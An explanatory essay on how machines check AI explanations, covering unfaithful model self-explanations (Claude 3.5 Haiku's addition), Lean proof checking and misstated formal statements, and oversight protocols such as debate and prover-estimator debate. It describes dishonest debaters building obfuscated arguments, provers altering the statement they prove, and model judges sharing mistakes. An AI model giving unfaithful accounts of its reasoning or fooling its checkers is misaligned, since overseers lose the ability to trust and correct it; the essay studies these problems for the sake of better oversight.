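# Checking AI explanations with other machines, and how short summaries of model reasoning can mislead

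## What it means to explain a model's answer, and what a check can test

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Companies train these models on huge amounts of human writing, and people use them to answer questions in medicine, law, programming and mathematics. A model can usually give reasons along with its answer, such as the steps of a calculation or the symptoms that point to a diagnosis. An *explanation* is any account of why a model gave an answer, or of what one of its internal states represents, whoever wrote it.

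People use explanations to decide whether to trust answers. But explanations can be long and technical, and there are too many for people to read, so researchers have begun to use machines to check them. A *checker* is a program or a model that accepts, rejects or scores an explanation. The value of its approval depends on what it compared with what. A reader told only that an explanation "passed" can easily assume it has a property that nobody tested.

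### From the computation to the reader

Several things stand between a model's internal workings and the person who acts on its answer, and they come from different hands.

For each piece of text it reads, the model holds a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at each of many successive layers, and every layer computes new lists from the old ones. Programmers did not write these computations. An automatic training process produced them by making a vast number of small adjustments. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes and that its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

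Many current models then write a *reasoning trace*, which researchers also call a chain of thought: text that the model produces for itself before its final answer. Ronacher, a programmer who writes about these systems, complains that the industry has made traces sound exotic when they "really are just text". The model generates trace and answer in the same way, and special markers tell the surrounding software which is which. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, accordingly treat the two as joint outputs of a single model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes out the order in which they appear:

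r ~ p(r | x), and then y ~ p(y | x, r)

The model draws a trace r given the question x, then draws an answer y given both. Because it still has the question when it answers, the answer need not depend on the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from question to answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. If the trace contains everything in the question that bears on the answer, then once the trace is known, the question adds little or nothing to what is known about the answer, and the conditional mutual information I(x; y | r) is close to zero. If the model uses the second route, the trace may still look sensible, and may even correlate with the answer, without representing the computation behind it.

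A model can also explain an answer after giving it. Sun distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems that learn to do both within one architecture. An explanation written after an answer cannot have helped produce it and can at best describe what did. Other explanations come from outside the model, as when a researcher or a second model describes one of its internal states.

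Users may see only a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text that stands in for the trace. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. For Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary, and the reasoning model never sees it, so it can't correct mistakes. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves out the thinking text by default, and developers have to ask for the summary. Readers usually have no original to compare a summary with.

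### An addition and its explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Anthropic had released the lightweight model in October 2024.

Individual units inside a language model tend to serve many unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in for the model that approximately reproduces its activations using 30 million components that are easier to interpret, called features. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, they recorded its activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds whenever the total is about 92, for example, shows up as a diagonal band on a chart of the results. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others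 in producing the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel pathways. In the approximate one, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other pathway uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table turns them into "the sum ends in 5". The two results then combine, and the model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

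Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in a conversation, where it answered in one word, and then asked it briefly how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but it does not match the graph. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too and found that the model used the same features as in the bare sum, so the conversation had not made it switch to the school method.

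They think the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote in its training text, while training directly shaped its ability to add, with no such text to imitate. If so, the model's explanation of addition need not be connected to how it adds, and the mismatch is roughly what we should expect.

The researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they publish are the successes. The graph describes the stand-in, which captures the real model incompletely, so they use it to form hypotheses and test these by altering features in the original model and watching its output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, calls their results on the algorithms inside language models suggestive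 but not definitive. Dalton also worries that the circuits found so far in research on arithmetic might be incidental to what the models really do, because nobody has yet found an internal representation that changes an output digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the computation alone. The model may still use a carry in the part of the computation that the graph misses. Even so, the graph doesn't support the model's explanation and gives a detailed alternative, which is enough to make the explanation doubtful as a description of the model.

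### Five questions about one explanation

The question of whether the model's explanation of 36 + 59 was good combines five questions, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Name | What a check has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Correctness | The answer with the facts |
| Do the stated reasons support it? | Validity | The reasons with the conclusion |
| Do the reasons describe what produced it? | Faithfulness | The explanation with the model's computation |
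| Does the summary keep what matters? | Summary fidelity | The summary with the text it shortens |
| Does the reader judge better for having read it? | Utility | The reader's decisions with and without it |

The answer is right, and the stated reasons support it. Six and nine make 15, the 5 stays in the ones column, the 1 moves to the tens column, and three, five and one make 9. This relation between reasons and conclusion is called *validity*, and a checker can test it without knowing anything about Claude 3.5 Haiku. In formal proof checking, a program likewise verifies each step of an argument without examining whatever produced it.

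Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu also warns against confusing this with giving a correct argument for the answer, since the correct argument does not depend on how the model decided. The school method is a correct argument for 95, but judging by the graph, it poorly describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached that answer.

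Suppose a pupil does the same sum on paper and then writes down, word for word, the explanation that the model gave. The pupil's explanation is faithful but the model's is not, even though the texts are identical. So no checker, however clever, can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful. It needs evidence about the system the text describes. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A second language model that reads only the explanation has the same limitation. Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and in full, researchers must use indirect tests, which Sun describes as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

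The explanation in the addition example partly matches the graph. It begins with 6 + 9, and the graph does contain a step that looks up what numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1 or the sum of the tens. Jacovi and Goldberg would expect such mixed verdicts. They argue that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. If a single difference is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method fails and the label becomes useless. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of input, so that one could say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

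Nearly everyone would grant that the model's explanation is *plausible*, since it is clear and matches what the reader learned at school. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the property of being convincing about a model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. The table leaves plausibility out because it guarantees nothing about the answer or the model, but readers feel it directly and can mistake it for any of the other properties. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, presumably worse than one the judge could see was nonsense. Wang and colleagues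 raise a related concern that reasoning models often give more structured and superficially more persuasive responses, which makes the false claims in them look more credible.

An explanation can also be faithful without being valid. If a model reaches a wrong answer through a blunder, a faithful explanation includes that blunder. Jacovi and Goldberg say that researchers should be able to interpret incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones, and should keep human-provided correct answers out of tests of faithfulness. A checker that rewards sound arguments will score an accurate report of bad reasoning lower than a sound argument the model never used.

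*Summary fidelity* means that a summary keeps the claims, doubts and caveats in its source that bear on the reader's decision. Suppose a model works out a drug dose, and its trace mentions that it has assumed normal kidney function. A summary that gives the dose and the formula but omits the assumption may be accurate in every sentence, yet it fails because the nurse needed to check that assumption. Fidelity compares a summary only with its source, so a faithful summary repeats the source's errors. In the addition example, "the model added the digits and carried the 1" would be an excellent summary of the model's explanation, but it would give the reader the same false picture. A summary that described the two pathways would be closer to the truth about the model but would fail as a summary of that explanation.

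The last property, which Sun calls utility, is whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. An explanation can improve decisions even if it gets nothing right about the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. In their example, a system highlights the words in a text on which a model supposedly relied. When the model's answer is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they will accept more of the correct answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though every claim the system makes about the model's reasoning is false.

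The model's explanation of 36 + 59 gives the reader a short argument for checking that 95 is right without the model's help, but it is a misleading guide to which sums the model is likely to get wrong. A person who forgets to carry will typically be out by ten. A system that joins a rough estimate to an exact last digit might go wrong on other sums, for instance where the estimate falls about halfway between two candidate answers, and nothing in the model's explanation would lead the reader to check those.

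## What a proof checker settles, and what it leaves to the reader

Machines can test an explanation's validity more conclusively than any of its other properties, if someone has written the explanation as a formal proof. A *formal proof* is an argument in a language so exact that a program can check each step against fixed rules. People and AI systems write them in software called a *proof assistant*. Much research on AI and mathematics uses one called Lean, partly because of Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. Mathlib is the largest formal mathematics library available, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean.

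### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete Lean theorem, with its proof, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. Its assumptions are that the natural number a is twice some number k and the natural number b is twice some number m (∃ means "there exists"), and its conclusion is that a + b is also twice some number. The last three lines are the proof. The `obtain` lines pick out k and m, and the final line uses k + m as the required number, then justifies it by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m and multiplying out 2(k + m).

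Lean runs these commands to build a much longer proof with every step spelled out, then passes that proof to a small program called the kernel. The kernel has a short list of rules. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" and a proof of P together make a proof of Q. The kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows a rule. If the last line had offered k × m instead of k + m, Lean would have reported an error.

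The kernel checks the finished proof, so mistakes in the rest of the software or in the commands may prevent a proof from being built, but they can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one. It checks a language model's proof the same way it checks a careful mathematician's, however many of the model's attempts failed first. The kernel itself could contain a bug, and *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges this risk but still calls kernel checking the most rigorous method available.

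A prover might also cheat by changing the statement it was asked to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, guarded against this when they gave AI systems 68 conjectures drawn from the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. They kept their own copy of each Lean statement and used a separate program, Comparator, to judge submissions. Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves the identical statement, leaves every definition in that statement unchanged, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs. With one attempt at each conjecture and a limit of $300 per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and nobody had to referee its proofs to establish that they were valid. Four other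 models resolved none.

Human review is less reliable than a proof checker at catching errors in proofs. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) cites an erroneous result published in 1994 on the Busemann–Petty problem, a question in geometry, and argues that formalizing it would probably have exposed the flaw at once.

### What the statement means

Lean's kernel establishes that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Most people read only an English sentence about that statement, so somebody has to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

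A formal statement can differ from what a reader takes it to mean in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so `2 - 5 = 0` is a theorem. The proof is correct, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will be misled.

*Formal Conjectures* documents such errors in a collection of 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems, maintained by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By the time of the paper, contributors had found and fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. In about 48 per cent of these, the translator had misstated the problem, for example by dropping a condition. In another 35 per cent, the translator had misunderstood how Lean represents something, such as subtraction.

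One faulty definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but Lean treats the coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power as 0, which is even. So no polynomial met the definition, and any claim of the form "every such polynomial has property P" would have been trivially true. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the highest power.

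An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly from the original problem but were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and these are the ones that could mislead someone reading the news, because a correct proof of a weakened statement looks just like a breakthrough. The maintainers run automated provers over the collection, and when they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. They therefore check by hand any claimed solution to an open problem, even after the kernel has accepted it.

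### Erdős problem 124

Bloom, who wrote *FrontierMath Erdős* with Adamczewski, runs a website that collects problems Erdős posed. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Nguyễn (2025) reported on 30 November that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 from the site in Lean by itself. Nguyễn asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first needed to confirm that the Lean statement was the right one and that nobody had already published a solution.

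The problem starts with some whole numbers, each at least 3, that serve as bases. Each base d has a list of powers 1, d, d², d³ and so on. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of some of the listed powers, using each entry at most once. Erdős's condition was that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet it exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

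The documentation for the collection, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, now has two main versions. Lightly simplified, the one that Aristotle proved is:

```
∀ D, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, 1/(d - 1) →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0
```

D is the set of bases, `∀` means "for all", and `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all large enough n". The 0 at the end means that the powers start from d⁰, which is 1. The other version is:

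```
∀ k, k ≠ 0 → ∀ D, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, 1/(d - 1) →
  D.gcd id = 1 →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
```

Here the powers start from dᵏ, and the clause `k ≠ 0` rules out starting from 1. The clause `D.gcd id = 1` requires that no number larger than 1 divides all the bases. Without it the claim would be false, because if every base were even, every sum of their powers would be even too.

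With the 1s allowed, a few lines of algebra solve the problem. List the powers of all the bases together in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. If every entry in such a list is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Let x be any entry. For each base d, the powers of d that come before x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵐ is the next power of d. Since dᵐ is at least x, adding over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, as required.

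The argument no longer works without the 1s. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no combination makes 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The question becomes whether such gaps eventually stop, which the algebra above doesn't answer.

Bloom wrote in the thread that Aristotle's proof was correct and that Erdős had posed the problem in this form in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. But the original 1996 paper, which Erdős wrote with Burr, Graham and Li, contained a harder version, which Aristotle's solution did not appear to address. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. The Lean proof therefore matched a published question, but the label "Erdős problem 124" was misleading because it covered both versions. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had at first included an extra condition by accident, but Aristotle's proof did not need it.

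Counts of solved problems can mislead in the same way. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine Lean statements covering seven problems, and consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, the system disproved the claim under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

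Sometimes nobody has written down the intended statement. *Formal Conjectures* lists Erdős problem 728 as a case where the error was in the source text. An AI-written Lean proof later resolved the problem, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates that proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people can read it.

The simplest protection is for whoever publishes a proof to describe what it leaves unproved. An entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, does this for a proof about the unit-distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The entry shows that the proof uses only the standard axioms, and it includes a warning that the theorem is weaker than the version in a well-known benchmark.

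### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI said that such a breakdown can occur, and released a paper and a Lean proof.

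The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle it. Under A and B, a fluid with no external force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a fluid breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force. OpenAI's result, which concerns a fluid under an external force, confirms C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. That counts as a solution under the official wording, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no external force. The force is not mentioned in the headline or one-line summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), or in the opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement. Readers of either could easily conclude that a fluid can break down without one.

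The Lean statement was better protected than the English one. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the statement already in the public collection and changed only technical details such as notation, so the prover did not choose what counted as success. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

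### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to a Retraction Watch report relayed in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, perhaps because OpenAI counts other kinds of checking as verification. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain problems and promised to fix them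 quickly. Months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

The problems appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI said it found the errors in an internal audit. A kernel would catch a sign error that broke a proof. It can't catch a bad citation, and it will accept a theorem with an unnecessarily strong hypothesis if the proof works.

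Mathematicians outside the company have mostly objected that the work is hard to assess. According to 24tv.ua's Russian-language report *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), one mathematician said a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected to the claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His objection also applies to the formalized papers, since a Lean proof doesn't record how many attempts or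 how much human help it took.

A Lean proof doesn't settle who deserves credit for a result. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Explanations with no formal statement

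Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't check a claim until someone can state it formally. Buzzard's example in the 2025 thread was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve. At the time, Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Mathematicians at least know what those definitions should be, so what remains is to write them in Mathlib.

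Most explanations people want from an AI model are harder to formalize. A doctor might read that a patient's symptoms point to pneumonia rather than bronchitis. Before a proof checker could check this, someone would have to define "point to" and state the medical facts behind the conclusion as assumptions. The checker would then test whether the conclusion followed from those assumptions, but the doctor's doubts would be about the assumptions themselves.

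Explanations of why a model acted as it did are also hard to state formally. Lean can easily prove that 36 + 59 = 95. In principle, somebody could prove in Lean that a trained model outputs 95 when given that sum, because the model is a long series of arithmetic operations on stored numbers. But Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer by saying it had carried the 1. To test that formally, a researcher would need a definition of which patterns of activations count as carrying, and researchers have not agreed on one. Anyone who proposed one would have to judge, like the readers of problem 124, whether the formal version means what the English does.

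A valid proof also doesn't show how a model found it, just as the school method didn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku added. With its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. No kernel can check whether those summaries are accurate, so human readers or other language models have to do it.

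## Language models as checkers of other models' explanations

Most explanations have no formal statement for a proof checker to work on, so developers often ask a second language model to check them. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. It was tested on five prediction programs, one of which uses ten facts about a person to predict whether their income is above the median. A standard technique called SHAP scores how much each fact influences the program's predictions. Non-specialists find these scores hard to read, so one language model, the explainer, turns them into a paragraph of plain English. A different language model, the verifier, then accepts or rejects the paragraph. If the verifier rejects it, the explainer receives the reasons and tries again, up to ten times.

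The researchers labelled the explainers' paragraphs by hand to test the verifiers. One explainer, gpt-oss:20b, wrote 940 paragraphs, of which 209 had flaws such as a missing fact or an invented cause. The best verifier, qwen3:30b, rejected 182 of the 209 and passed 27. It also rejected 18 sound paragraphs. The paper's text gives the number of flawed paragraphs blocked as 164, but its table gives 182, and 164 is what remains after subtracting the 18 mistaken rejections. With qwen3:30b, the share of flawed paragraphs among those that would reach readers fell from 22 per cent to under 4 per cent. Another verifier, deepseek-r1:14b, passed 200 of the 209, so readers would have seen flaws about as often as with no verifier.

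The verifier compares the paragraph with the scores and never examines the income program, so it would approve an accurate paragraph about misleading scores. Mermigkis and colleagues call the property they test faithfulness, but it is closer to summary fidelity.

Any general case for trusting such a verifier, on this or any other comparison, needs four premises:

1. Checking an explanation is easier than producing it.
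2. The checker makes its mistakes in different places from the explainer.
3. Training an explainer against a checker makes it clearer, and not merely more persuasive.
4. The chain of checkers ends in something sound.

### Checking is easier than explaining

Several methods of machine checking assume that a good explanation is easier to recognise than to write, just as it is quicker to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find those factors given only 8,633. *Critique models*, for example, describe the flaws they find in another model's answer, so a person can check specific complaints instead of the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues developed them in 2022 to assist human evaluators, and McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used them in 2024 to find bugs in code written by language models.

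*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more elaborate method called *debate*, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then look up the version number instead of reviewing the whole program.

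Using a critic works only if the critic can find the faulty step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates they ran between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. Fast tests show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, and common forms of encryption depend on how hard it is to factor such numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If it picks a range at random, it will probably pick one without a factor, and the dishonest debater can divide that range into ten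 again.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the argument obviously depends on a very hard search. But they believed they could build arguments with the same structure for every physics question in their experiments, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The debater starts from an answer that may be false and supports it with a claim that would have about an even chance of being true even if the answer were false. It then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats this until it either reaches a claim that happens to be true or has enough false ones to defend the answer easily. The debater may not know which claims are false.

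Finding no mistake in a few randomly chosen steps of a long argument is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and a checker examines 20 at random, it has a 2 per cent chance of examining the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions lack such arguments.

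They also point out that honest debaters may have to argue for a conclusion differently from how they reached it. An expert often relies on concepts and instincts that a layperson doesn't share, so an argument the layperson can check may be much longer than the expert's own reasoning and structured differently. Pressure to be checkable therefore gives an explainer a reason to be unfaithful to its actual reasoning, even when it is trying to be honest.

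Asking the explainer to write out every step doesn't solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a human could judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's job instead. Their protocol has a *prover* and an *estimator*:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few claims.
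2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. It doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks a claim to examine, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it into smaller claims. The estimator gives probabilities for these too.
4. If the new probabilities imply a different figure for the larger claim, in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns points in proportion to the gap.
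5. The last claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces the estimator's probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false and that each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, which is consistent because it expects exactly one false claim. The prover then has to pick a claim, and it will probably pick a true one, for which 90 per cent is only 10 points too low. If the prover does the same thing again, the gap shrinks to about 1 point, so it gains almost nothing from its obfuscation. In the older kind of debate, the opponent had to name the false claim. With ten claims at each of four levels, an opponent guessing at random would reach the flaw about once in 10,000 debates, too rarely to train a model on.

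The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the individual claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is 4 for a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, since a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each study has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 8 per cent. But for an argument with 50 steps, all of them necessary, ρ can be as high as 50, and the same 2 per cent chance of error in each step could make the chance of a wrong conclusion as high as 100 per cent. The estimator can defeat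 the 50-step argument by slightly underestimating the probability of each step, even if every step is correct.

Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Most explanations of AI answers contain both kinds of claim, and many probably depend on a single assumption, such as normal kidney function in the drug-dose example.

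The guarantees are theoretical and hold on average, not for every question. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs only modestly more computation than the prover. But the proof's method for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator another way. Three of the six authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, caused by how that version defined stability.

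### The checker makes its mistakes in different places

A short argument with one clear flaw may still get past a checker that shares the explainer's misconception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two good models agree often just by both being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

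κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.69, and both are wrong on 15 per cent of the questions. Each model then shares three-quarters of the other's mistakes. If one checked the other's answers, it would catch only a quarter of the errors, despite being right 80 per cent of the time. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

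Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is expected, because a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve high scores. But the relationship held for every judge after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

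*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judging answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones. A checker weaker than the explainer will sometimes reject an explanation because it is better than the checker's own.

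Models may share more mistakes as they improve. When Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. The data came from multiple-choice tests and can't show what caused the trend, though question difficulty seemed to explain little of it. Those models are now old, but several studies from September 2026 find that shared mistakes persist. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company, so choosing a checker from another company may achieve little. It also found that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper and faster kind of judge alongside language models and found that the two kinds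 made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more expensive models.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gave 32 models three sets of questions about what sentences imply. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in one set, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions in each set would have been far below one. As the paper acknowledges, some of these disagreements may come from hard or ambiguous questions rather than from anything the models share. Some of the human answers may also be wrong. Either way, a unanimous verdict from a panel of models is much weaker evidence than 32 independent opinions would be.

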